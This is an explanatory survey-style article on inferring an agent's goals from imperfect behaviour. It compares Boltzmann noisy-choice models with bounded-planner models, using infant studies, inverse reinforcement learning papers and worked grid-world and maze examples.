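# Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour: bounded planners and Boltzmann-noisy agents

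## Reading goals from imperfect behaviour

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent can be a person, a robot or a character in a computer game, and the observer can be a person or a program. Psychologists study goal inference because people do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Computer scientists want programs that can do it too, because a program that is wrong about a person's goals is not much help to them.

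Goals are harder to infer from behaviour because agents don't always take the best route to them. People set off without their keys, take a wrong turning, or drop one approach for another. An observer therefore has to assume something about how agents go wrong, and researchers have built two families of models on different assumptions. In the Boltzmann model, the agent knows how good every action is but chooses among them with some random noise. In the bounded-planner model, the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on that unfinished plan, and then plans again.

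### Infants and failed attempts

Small children behave as if they can infer what someone is trying to do from failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave forty 18-month-olds five toys built for the experiment, so none of the children had seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard on both ends. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart, and another ten watched an adult try three times and fail, with a hand slipping off one end each time. Of the twenty controls, ten saw no demonstration and ten saw the adult handle the toys for just as long without attempting the act. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had seen only failures produced the intended act in 80% of trials, and those who had seen it done successfully did so in 76%. The two control groups produced it in 24% and 20% of trials.

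In a second experiment, with sixty other children, half watched a machine instead of an adult. Its pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outward and slid off the ends much as fingers would. Of the children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the toy apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers read goals into the movements of people but not of objects.

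A serious alternative explanation is that the infants learned how the toys fit together without inferring what the adult wanted. One of the toys was a string of beads and a cylinder, and in the failed attempts the beads touched the cylinder's rim before they fell. A child could learn from this that beads go into cylinders. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this idea by adding a group of infants who saw each toy only before and after the act, while a cardboard screen hid the adult's hands. Infants produced the intended act in 76% of trials after a full demonstration, 54% after failed attempts, 48% after the screened version and 25% in the control group. The failed-attempt and screened groups did not differ reliably, but with ten infants per group, neither did the screened and control groups, so this comparison is far from conclusive.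 The infants' first actions are a bigger problem for Meltzoff's conclusion. After failed attempts, their first action was the intended one only 32% of the time, against 60% after a full demonstration, so some of them may have discovered the intended act by playing with the toy.

Helping is a better test, because the infant has to do something for the adult, often something the adult never did. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had a problem. Each situation had a matched control in which similar events happened but nobody had a problem. In one situation, the adult dropped a marker and tried and failed to reach it; in the control, the adult threw the marker on the floor on purpose. Twelve infants saw each problem, and the other twelve saw its control.

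The infants helped reliably in six of the ten situations, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or said anything. In the most telling case, a spoon fell through a hole into a box, and the adult tried to grasp it through the hole, unaware of a flap on the side. Infants opened the flap and fetched the spoon, but not when the adult had thrown it in deliberately. Copying can't explain this, since the adult never touched the flap. The other four situations produced no reliable difference, and three young chimpanzees helped only when the human was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a goal is easier to read from an outstretched arm than from other kinds of trouble.

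### What the observer has to assume

A small example introduces the terms needed to describe what such an observer computes. In a room divided into a three-by-three grid of squares, a shopper stands in the middle of the bottom row. A café is in the top left corner and a bookshop is in the top right.

The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, which here is the square the shopper is on. An *action* is a step to a neighbouring square. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens from the agent's point of view. For a shopper who wants coffee, suppose it is 10 for entering the café and −1 for every step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The *value of an action* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The café is three steps away,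 so stepping left or up is worth 7 to the coffee-seeker. Stepping right is worth only 5, because it adds two steps to the trip. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, such as "left, up, up". Unlike a policy, it doesn't specify what to do if the shopper ends up on a square outside the planned route.

In reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from observed behaviour. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that developed separately and arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application that they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Goal inference is the case of IRL in which the reward is for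 reaching a goal, usually one from a short list.

The standard tool for it is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal)

The term on the left is the posterior, which is how probable a goal is after the observer sees the behaviour. The first term on the right is the prior, which is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. The last term is the likelihood, which is how probable the behaviour would be if the agent had that goal.

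Suppose the observer thinks the café and the bookshop equally probable, and then sees the shopper step right. The map shows that this is a bad step for someone who wants coffee, but not how often coffee-seekers take bad steps, so the observer has to guess. Say the observer guesses that shoppers take a bad step one time in ten, whichever shop they want, and split the other nine-tenths evenly between the two good steps. Then a step right has probability 0.45 if the shopper wants the bookshop and 0.10 if they want the café, so the posterior for the bookshop is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If the observer guesses one time in four instead, the posterior is 0.375/0.625, or 60%. The evidence and the prior are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed rate of bad steps.

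An observer who assumes that shoppers never make mistakes does worse. After the step right, this observer is certain that the shopper's goal is the bookshop. If the shopper then turns round and walks to the café, the behaviour has probability zero under both goals, and Bayes' rule gives no posterior.

Some detours have a good reason, such as the shopper having seen a friend. Rawat and Rust note that economists usually explain apparent randomness this way, as a response to something the observer can't see. The agent may also hold a false belief. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people an animated student looking for lunch. The student walks past a Korean food truck, rounds a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that the student most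 wanted Mexican food, though no Mexican truck was in the scene. Their inference makes sense only if the student planned sensibly around a mistaken belief. The Boltzmann and bounded-planner models address the remaining cases, in which the agent can see the whole map and still goes wrong.

### Two accounts of error

A Boltzmann agent knows the value of every action in every state and makes mistakes only when choosing between actions. It is more likely to choose better actions, so small errors are common and serious ones are rare. A single number, the rationality parameter β, sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Each choice is random and depends only on the current state, so one mistake can make another more likely only by changing the state the agent is in. According to Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, most Bayesian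 models of how people infer others' mental states have handled mistakes only in this way.

A bounded planner searches ahead until it has used up its limited search budget, η, and then carries out the best partial plan it has found. It plans again when the plan runs out or when something unexpected happens. Its mistakes come from what its search missed, so they occur in runs. The agent may take ten steps in the wrong direction, each one following its plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, developed the version of this model that Alanqary and colleagues later tested against human judgements.

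Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house without their keys. If they turn back just outside the door, they might have made a slip in action. If they walk all the way to the bus stop first, they have more probably made a bad plan. A Boltzmann agent could also walk to the bus stop, but only through a long string of independent slips that all happened to take it in the same direction.

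### Doors, Keys and Gems

Both groups of researchers used a puzzle in which this difference matters. Doors, Keys and Gems is a grid maze with three gems of different colours, and the agent wants exactly one. Locked doors block some corridors, and keys lie on the floor. Each key opens one door and is then used up. The observer sees the whole maze and every move, and has to work out which gem the agent wants.

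The puzzle is small enough for a person to grasp easily, though it has around 100,000 possible states. It is useful because some mistakes are permanent. A wrong step in an open room adds only two moves, one out and one back, but wasting a key in this maze can make the gem unreachable. Suppose the red gem is behind two doors, and the agent has one key, with two more in another part of the maze. A far-sighted agent would collect those two first. A short-sighted one uses its key on the first door and reaches the second with no key left and none within reach. This is an *irreversible failure*, meaning that no sequence of actions can now lead to the red gem.

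Most people watching would say that the agent wanted the red gem and made a mistake. What a program should infer is much less obvious. An agent that knew the value of every action would have had very little reason to open that door if it wanted the red gem, but an agent that planned only a few steps ahead might well have opened it. In other mazes in the set, the agent only has to walk back for a key it passed earlier, which takes extra time but leaves the gem within reach.

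### What "fits better" can mean

One of the two models can fit better than the other in at least three senses, and evidence that it fits better in one sense is not necessarily evidence that it does in the others.

One way to compare models of imperfect agents is by how well they predict what the agents do. The data are the agents' own choices, and the better model gives higher probability to the moves they actually make. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) treats each human decision as a mixture of policies that look different numbers of steps ahead, with the mixture depending on the state. It was partly inspired by a 2012 study by Huys and colleagues, in which models that cut the search short explained people's choices better than a model that searched to the end.

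It can also mean *matching what human observers infer*. The data here are the judgements of people who watch an agent and say what they think it wants. A model could match these judgements very well and still describe agents poorly, if people share a wrong theory of one another.

Or it can mean *recovering the true goal*. To score this, researchers must know the goal independently, for instance because they programmed the agent. They must also consider how the behaviour was produced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated their main set of imperfect routes with their own bounded-planner model, which gives an advantage to an observer that assumes bounded planning. They also ran tests on routes from other kinds of agent, including a few people.

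The infant studies use the second meaning, and Meltzoff's study shows how it can differ from the third. According to a footnote in that paper, the adult was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. Strictly speaking, then, children who "read the intention" got the adult's goal wrong, although they gave the answer any adult viewer would have given.

### Failing and not wanting

For machines that help people, recovering the true goal matters most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such machines must understand how people routinely fail, and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired." A person who misses a savings target every year may still badly want to save. An assistant that learns only from the bank statements could conclude that the person prefers spending, and help with that instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also worry that a program good at reading people's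 aims is useful for surveillance and manipulation.

Bayes' rule makes their point about failure more precise. A failure counts against a goal only to the extent that an agent with that goal would have been less likely to act this way than an agent with a different one. Failure can therefore be evidence for a goal, against it, or neither, depending on the error model. In the maze, the agent that wastes its key on the red gem's first door can no longer reach the red gem, but an observer who expects short-sighted planning can infer from this mistake that the agent wanted it.

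Current systems differ considerably in how they allow for human error. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes an assistant that makes suggestions to a user with limited judgement and accounts for those limits when learning from the user's responses. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists among its limitations the assumption that humans always act rationally and make no mistakes. An observer that applied this assumption strictly would rule out the red gem on seeing a person open the wrong door in the maze, while most people would conclude from the same action that the red gem was the goal.

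## The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

A Boltzmann agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Written out in full, the formula is:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all actions available in that state

The values depend on the goal, since a step towards the café is worth more to someone who wants coffee. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

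Suppose the shopper in the three-by-three grid wants the bookshop and is in the bottom right corner, two squares below it. The shopper can only go up, which is worth 8, or left, which is worth 6 because it makes the trip two steps longer.

| β | Probability of going up (worth 8) | Probability of going left (worth 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |

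As β grows, the mistake becomes rarer but never impossible. Only the difference between the values matters, so values of 108 and 106 would give the same table. Worse mistakes are much rarer. If going left added four steps instead of two, a shopper with a β of 1 would go left 2% of the time instead of 12%.

β has no natural scale. Someone who counts the same rewards in pence instead of pounds gets values 100 times larger, and needs a β 100 times smaller to describe the same behaviour. A β of 1 in one study therefore tells us nothing about whether its agents were more careful than the agents in another.

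### Where the formula comes from

The oldest part of the formula comes from *Individual Choice Behavior*, a 1959 book by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Luce's axiom about choice implies what Decision Science News calls the ratio rule: if each option has a positive strength, the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain that this rule becomes the Boltzmann formula when the options are ways of moving through the world and each option's strength is the exponential of its reward. However, Luce's theory was about choices between a few distinct options, whereas possible movements are many and not distinct from one another.

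Economists derive the same formula for agents who never make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, every option comes with a random bonus or penalty that the agent can see and the observer can't, and the agent always picks the option with the best total. If these bonuses and penalties follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, the agent's choices look exactly like Boltzmann choices to the observer. So even a perfect fit to the formula wouldn't show that the agent had made any errors.

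In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues started from a different problem, which was to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. They described each route by its features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and required their model's routes to have the same features on average as the drivers' routes. Many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows. Any other would favour some routes for reasons that aren't in the data. The solution gives each route a probability proportional to exp(reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the route's features. It has no separate β because scaling all the weights has the same effect as changing β.

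This version puts the noise on whole routes, while the formula at the start of this section puts it on single steps, and the two can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own, and the other two share their first stretch before they fork. With noise on routes, each road has probability 1/3. With noise on steps, the driver first chooses between two equally good exits from A, so the separate road has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. The step-based probabilities may also be different for the return trip from B, though the roads are the same.

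Ziebart and colleagues compared the two versions on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips kept out of the training data, the route-level model's best guess matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the step-level model and 72.4% for a guess that drivers take the fastest route. Applying the noise to whole routes rather than individual steps therefore improved the match by only 1.5 percentage points.

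### Inferring a goal, step by step

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir turned the step-level model into a general method for inferring rewards. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, rather than exploring. They also assume that its policy is fixed, meaning that what it does in a state doesn't depend on the time or on what it did earlier. This second assumption allows the observer to multiply the probabilities of separate steps. Ramachandran and Amir describe their β as the observer's confidence that the agent can choose good actions, which is a little different from treating it as a fact about the agent.

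Suppose a shopper starts in the middle of the bottom row, steps right, steps back, and then steps left into the corner below the café. The observer at first thinks the café and the bookshop are equally likely goals, and assumes β = 1.

The observer first works out the value of every action in every square, once for someone who wants the café and once for someone who wants the bookshop. As before, going left or up from the starting square is worth 7 to someone who wants the café, and going right is worth 5. For someone who wants the bookshop, left and right swap values.

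The observer then puts these values into the formula. A coffee-seeker on the starting square goes left or up with probability 0.468 each, and right with probability 0.063. In the bottom right corner, a coffee-seeker is equally likely to go up or left, because both lead to the café in four steps.

For each goal, the observer then multiplies the probabilities of the observed steps and divides the result by the total across all goals so that the posteriors add up to 1.

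| Observed step | Probability if the goal is the café | Probability if it is the bookshop | Posterior for the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.063 | 0.468 | 12% |
| Back left | 0.500 | 0.119 | 36% |
| Left again | 0.468 | 0.063 | 81% |

The Boltzmann observer's estimate of the goal shifts smoothly, and three steps are enough to move it from strongly favouring the bookshop to strongly favouring the café.

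With two shops, this takes very little work. Ramachandran and Amir allow any reward in any state, which gives infinitely many candidates, so their program takes a random walk through the possible reward functions, visiting the more probable ones more often. Solving the problem from scratch for each new reward function would be slow, so the program stores the best policy for the current one and reuses it. This helps because a small change in the rewards usually changes the best policy only slightly, if at all.

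Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and it recovered the true rewards considerably better than an earlier IRL algorithm. Neither kind of agent was a Boltzmann agent. One had stopped learning a little before it reached the best policy, and the other planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The result is encouraging, but they set the planning horizon only slightly short of what the problem needed, so the second agent was only slightly short-sighted.

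Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed the same kind of inference as a theory of how people understand one another. On this account, a person watching the shopper uses a rough model of how people plan to infer the goal from the actions. Here the Boltzmann model describes what observers expect agents to do, whether or not agents behave that way.

### Scoring whole plans

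Researchers in automated planning call goal inference *plan recognition*. They have fast programs, called planners, that find an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. Ramírez and Geffner used these programs to infer goals without calculating the value of every action in every state, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010).

Their starting point is that an agent with a given goal follows a plan with probability proportional to exp(−β × the plan's cost). A plan's probability therefore falls exponentially with its extra cost over the best plan. To find the likelihood of some observed actions exactly, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the plans that contain them. Ramírez and Geffner instead use only the cheapest plan on each side:

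P(observed actions | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × extra cost))

The extra cost is the minimum cost of a plan that includes the observed actions, minus the minimum cost of a plan that doesn't. The observer runs the planner twice for each goal, once to find each minimum. The observed actions don't have to be consecutive, so the method still works when the observer misses some of the agent's actions.

In one of their examples, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F, takes a roundabout path to E. Their earlier method kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted a perfect plan, and would have ruled out all six. The newer method ranks the goals. After six steps, the path so far has an extra cost of about 3.2 if the agent wants A, but only about 0.8 if it wants C. With a β of 1, those costs give likelihoods of 4% and 30%. E becomes the clear favourite by step 11.

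Comparing against the best plan that leaves out the observed actions helps the method distinguish between goals for which those actions are equally good. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally starts by going up, and three possible goals lie above it, one directly overhead, one up and to the left, and one up and to the right. Going up is a good first move for all three. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could just as well have started sideways, while an agent heading for the one overhead would have lost time by doing so. The method therefore rightly favours the goal overhead.

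Using only the best plans can give inaccurate probabilities when there are many good ones. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and only one of them contains the observed actions, the method gives those actions a probability of 1/2, as Ramírez and Geffner point out. Counting all four plans would give 1/4.

### What the model can't express

In the step-level model, an agent's earlier mistakes don't help an observer predict its next one if the observer already knows the agent's goal and current state. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, prove that this also holds when the noise applies to whole routes, because choosing a route this way is equivalent to following a fixed policy one step at a time. They give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days running. On day five,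 a Boltzmann observer who knows the office's location predicts route B as confidently as on day one.

This affects goal inference too. Suppose the model assigns a particular wrong step a probability of 12% each time. Five in a row then have a probability of about 1 in 40,000, even if all five came from one bad decision that the agent never reconsidered. The observer therefore counts one mistake as five separate pieces of evidence against the true goal.

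Another limit of the model is that the probability of an error depends on how much value it loses, not on how hard it was to avoid. A chess player can lose a queen by leaving it where a pawn can take it, or by missing a trap eight moves deep. If the two mistakes do equal damage in otherwise similar positions, a Boltzmann player makes them equally often. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with mazes that contain an orange star and a blue star. The agent prefers orange and goes to it when the path is easy to find. When the path takes more search to find, the agent settles for blue, even though the best path to orange is no longer than before. The Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities in both mazes because the values are the same.

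*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) reduces this problem by replacing the single β with a function of the state, so that agents can be more careless in some states than in others. The modeller still has to learn from data which states those are, because the formula doesn't explain why one state is harder than another.

The observer also has to solve the whole problem for every goal, including those the agent isn't pursuing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this burden cognitively implausible, and it also takes a lot of computation. Each extra door that can be open or locked doubles the number of states in a maze, and the observer needs action values for all of them. Ramírez and Geffner avoid calculating all these values, but they still need two good plans per goal. In one of their tests, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, so each inference requires solving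 40 planning problems. When the observer saw half of the agent's actions, a planner guaranteed to find an optimal plan took nearly 24 minutes on average, and the true word was always among the top-ranked ones. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word was among the top-ranked ones only 54% of the time.

Finally, the plan-level version assumes that the agent can always still reach its goal, so, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it can't handle irreversible failures. Once the agent in the maze has wasted its only key on the red gem's first door, no plan that includes that action ends with the red gem. The likelihood is therefore zero, and the observer rules out the red gem. The route-level model of Ziebart and colleagues has the same problem, because it includes only routes that reach the goal. The step-level version can avoid the problem if the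 observer gives dead ends a low but finite value. The result then depends on that value, which the observer can't determine from the agent's behaviour before the failure.

### Options that are nearly the same

Bobu and colleagues aim to fix a weakness that the Boltzmann model inherits from Luce. Suppose there are two equally good ways round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more paths are added on the right, almost identical to the first, the probability of going left drops to 25%, even though the left path is as good as before. The space of possible movements is full of such near-copies, so the problem arises often.

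Their model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path) ÷ total similarity of the path to all the available paths

Similarity is highest for paths with identical features and decreases as their features differ more. A group of identical paths counts as a single option. If no path resembles any other, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model.

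To test it, they asked people online to choose a path round an obstacle. In the control group, who had one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, and LESS predicted no change from 47.5%. The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one, though a sample of 37 could hardly have ruled out a modest effect of the extra paths. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

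The evidence that LESS improves inference is more mixed. In simulations comparing LESS with the Boltzmann model, the model that the simulated people followed was better at recovering their preferences. This confirms that having the right model helps, but the evidence that LESS is the right one still comes from the 37 people.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. No program can list every path the arm could take, so the observer compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. For the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers across samples than the Boltzmann model when the samples had 100 paths or fewer, but this advantage was gone at 300. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attribute this to the model learning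 too much from demonstrations that happen to have few near-copies, so that a few unusual ones dominate the result every time. This consistency doesn't show that the model was accurate, which the experiment couldn't check because nobody knew the true preferences.

### Errors that persist

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to entire policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × the total reward the policy is expected to earn)

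In this model, called the Boltzmann policy distribution, the agent chooses a policy at the start and keeps it. Good policies are more probable, but the agent may well choose one that contains a mistake, which it will then repeat whenever the same situation arises. After watching someone take route A for four days, the observer gives more weight to policies that take route A and predicts that the person will take it again on day five.

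There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn 1,000 random numbers into a policy. The training favoured policies that score well and differ from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies from the network, simulated an agent following each one, and trained a second network on the results to predict the agent's next action from everything it had done so far. This method uses no data from people, but it requires knowing the reward.

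They tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens, even though it learned only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

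The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is, because much of its error came from failing to predict that players would stand still. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing at that moment. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still not as well as the other two.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cook alongside a simulated human. Partners trained with the policy version did better in every kitchen than partners trained with the Boltzmann model. Partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as partners that couldn't, which is surprising because memory should have helped if the benefit came from adapting to each person's habits. They suggest that partners with memory may simply be harder to train.

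The players' goal was known, so these experiments don't test goal inference. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the right reward from behaviour either. That seems too strong. Bayes' rule uses only the relative likelihoods of the goals, so a model that predicts actions badly can still rank the goals correctly if it is about equally wrong for all of them. Their weaker claim, that better predictions should lead to better inference, is more plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

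Neither repair makes errors more likely on harder problems. In the policy version, the probability of a lasting mistake still depends on how much it hurts the agent's results, so our chess player is as likely to have a habit of leaving the queen next to a pawn as a habit of missing deep traps. The observer must also compute more, because it needs a distribution over policies for each goal.

### Why it remains the default

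The model is appealing partly because the observer needs only β, the rewards and a description of the environment. β is the only number to set, and researchers often set it by hand. Laidlaw and Dragan, for example, made their agents as noisy as they could without the agents' scores in the game falling to nearly zero. By contrast, a network that imitates people needs many recordings of them, and may not work in a kitchen that differs from those in the recordings.

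The step-level formula also gives every available action some probability, as long as the values are finite. So however strangely the agent behaves, the observer still has a posterior and can revise it later. The formula also works for much more than physical actions. Jacob and colleagues note that researchers have used it to model the paths people take, their stated preferences and their corrections of a robot.

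The model is also mathematically convenient. Its probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, so a program can learn the rewards by making many small adjustments that each improve the fit a little. In the taxi model, the program simply raises the weight on motorways if the drivers use more motorway than the model's routes do. When the outcome of each action is certain, as it is on a road map, this process can't get stuck on a second-best answer. A search budget is much harder to adjust this way because it is a whole number of states, and examining one more state may leave the agent's plan unchanged or send the agent in a different direction.

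## The bounded-planner model of limited search and replanning

In the bounded-planner model, an agent's goal affects its actions only through a plan, and the agent makes that plan with limited effort. The version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed has five parts:

1. *Goal prior.* The agent has one goal from a fixed list, such as the red, blue or yellow gem.
2. *Plan update.* The agent looks at the current state and either keeps its plan or extends it.
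3. *Action selection.* The agent takes the action that its plan gives for this state.
4. *State transition.* The action changes the state.
5. *Observation noise.* The observer receives a slightly unreliable record of the new state.

The first part happens once, and the other four repeat at every step. In the experiments, every goal on the list was equally probable at the start. The observer's record of the agent's position had a typical error of a quarter of a square, and each yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent was holding a key, had a 5% chance of being recorded wrongly.

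Unlike a Boltzmann agent, which chooses its actions with some randomness, the bounded planner always takes the next action in its plan. The puzzles are also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so every mistake comes from the plan update.

### How the agent updates its plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the plan update as a short program. It first checks whether the old plan has an action left and whether the agent is in a state the plan covers. If both are true, the agent keeps the plan without planning further or checking whether the plan is any good.

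If the agent has reached the end of its plan or is in an unexpected state, it draws a search budget η, the maximum number of states it will examine before acting. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution, which describes an agent that may lose patience as it searches. After each state, the agent considers giving up with probability 1 − q, and stops the r-th time this happens. The average budget is therefore r × q ÷ (1 − q).

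Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r to 2 and q to 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. About one search in ten stops before examining ten states, and about one in 28 examines 100 or more. Very short searches are rare because the most probable budget is 18 or 19 states, whereas it would be zero if r were 1.

The agent then spends its budget on a version of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of states that it could examine next, and scores each one:

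f = c + h

Here c is the cost of reaching that state from the agent's current one, and h is the heuristic, a quick estimate of the cost of getting from that state to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest f, then adds that state's neighbours to the list. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete plan that A* finds has the lowest possible cost. In the maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used the Manhattan distance as the heuristic, which is the number of squares across plus the number up or down to the gem, ignoring walls and doors.

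The bounded planner doesn't always examine the state with the lowest score. It picks the next state at random, with these probabilities:

P(next state examined) ∝ exp(−f ÷ γ)

This looks like the Boltzmann formula, but it governs which possibility the agent considers next, not which action it takes. The search noise γ sets how random that choice is, and as γ approaches zero, the search becomes ordinary A*.

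Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a γ of 0.1, which adds so little noise that it does little more than break ties. If every action costs 1, a state with an f of 7 is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen next than a state with an f of 6. With a γ of 0.5, it is only about seven times less likely. In the maze experiment of Alanqary and colleagues, the settings that best matched human judgements had a γ of 0.5, though the only other value they tried was 0.02.

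The search ends when it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The agent then extends its plan with the path to the last state examined and starts following it. That state usually has a low f value, but it may not be on any route to the goal.

### A corridor with a locked door

Suppose an agent is standing in a corridor, and the gem it wants is six squares to its right. A locked door fills the fourth of those squares. The only key is three squares to the agent's left, where the corridor ends. The agent wants to use as few actions as possible, so its best plan has 14: three steps left, pick up the key, six steps right, unlock the door, and three more steps right.

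The heuristic ignores the door, so ordinary A* examines the states in this order:

| Order | State examined | c | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting square | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | One step right | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | Two steps right | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Three steps right, in front of the door | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | One step left | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | Two steps left | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | Three steps left, beside the key | 3 | 9 | 12 |
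| 8 | The same square, holding the key | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A budget of 18 is enough to find the whole plan. With a budget of four, the search ends in front of the door, so the agent's plan is to take three steps right. It walks to the door, reaches the end of its plan, and searches again. If its new budget is at least eight, this search gets as far as picking up the key, and the agent walks back for it. The first plan adds six steps to its route.

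With a budget of five, six or seven, the agent correctly sets off to the left, but its search hasn't got as far as picking up the key. An observer who saw only those steps might think the agent had planned further ahead than it had.

The agent's errors persist because it doesn't reconsider a plan that still covers its current state. All three wrong steps come from one short search, so an observer who has explained the first has also explained the other two. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise would have to treat them as three independent random errors.

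Harder problems also produce more errors. Suppose the agent can now take thirty steps to the right before it reaches the door, instead of three, and the key has not moved. The search then has to examine 31 states before it looks left. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the probability that the budget runs out before then and the agent sets off the wrong way rises from about 3% to about 50%.

The first wrong step adds two moves in either corridor, so a Boltzmann agent with a β of 1 takes it 12% of the time in both. The bounded planner can therefore explain the part of the chess example that the Boltzmann model could not.

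### Mistakes the agent can't undo

The same process can make a goal unreachable. In the maze, opening the first of the red gem's two doors adds only 1 to f, and each step towards the gem after that leaves f unchanged. Each step away from the gem, towards the spare keys, adds 2. The search therefore explores paths through the first door well before paths to the spare keys. If the budget runs out while the search is between the doors, the agent commits to a plan that uses its only key on the first door.

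The model still works after this failure because its planner needs only a current state and a heuristic, and never checks that the goal is reachable. The trapped agent keeps making plans that lead towards the red gem, so an observer using this model, unlike one using the plan-level Boltzmann model, can still calculate how probable the agent's behaviour is given that goal.

The heuristic strongly affects which mistakes the agent makes. If the corridor agent's heuristic had accounted for the trip to fetch the key, a step left would have had an f of 14 and a step right an f of 16, and even a very short search would have sent it left. An observer who uses this model is therefore assuming something specific about what agents overlook. Alanqary and colleagues used a heuristic that accounts for walls but not doors, so their agents sometimes forget that they will need keys. In their second puzzle,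 a version of the block-spelling task, the heuristic tends not to account for a block being out of reach when another is on top of it, so the agents sometimes bury a letter they will need later.

The heuristic also separates this model from earlier models of short-sighted agents, in which the agent ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. If the only reward is a gem beyond that horizon, such an agent has no reason to go one way rather than another. The heuristic gives the bounded planner a direction even when its search ends far from the gem.

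The bounded-planner model is more demanding to set up than the Boltzmann model with its single β, because the observer has to choose a planner, a heuristic, r, q and γ.

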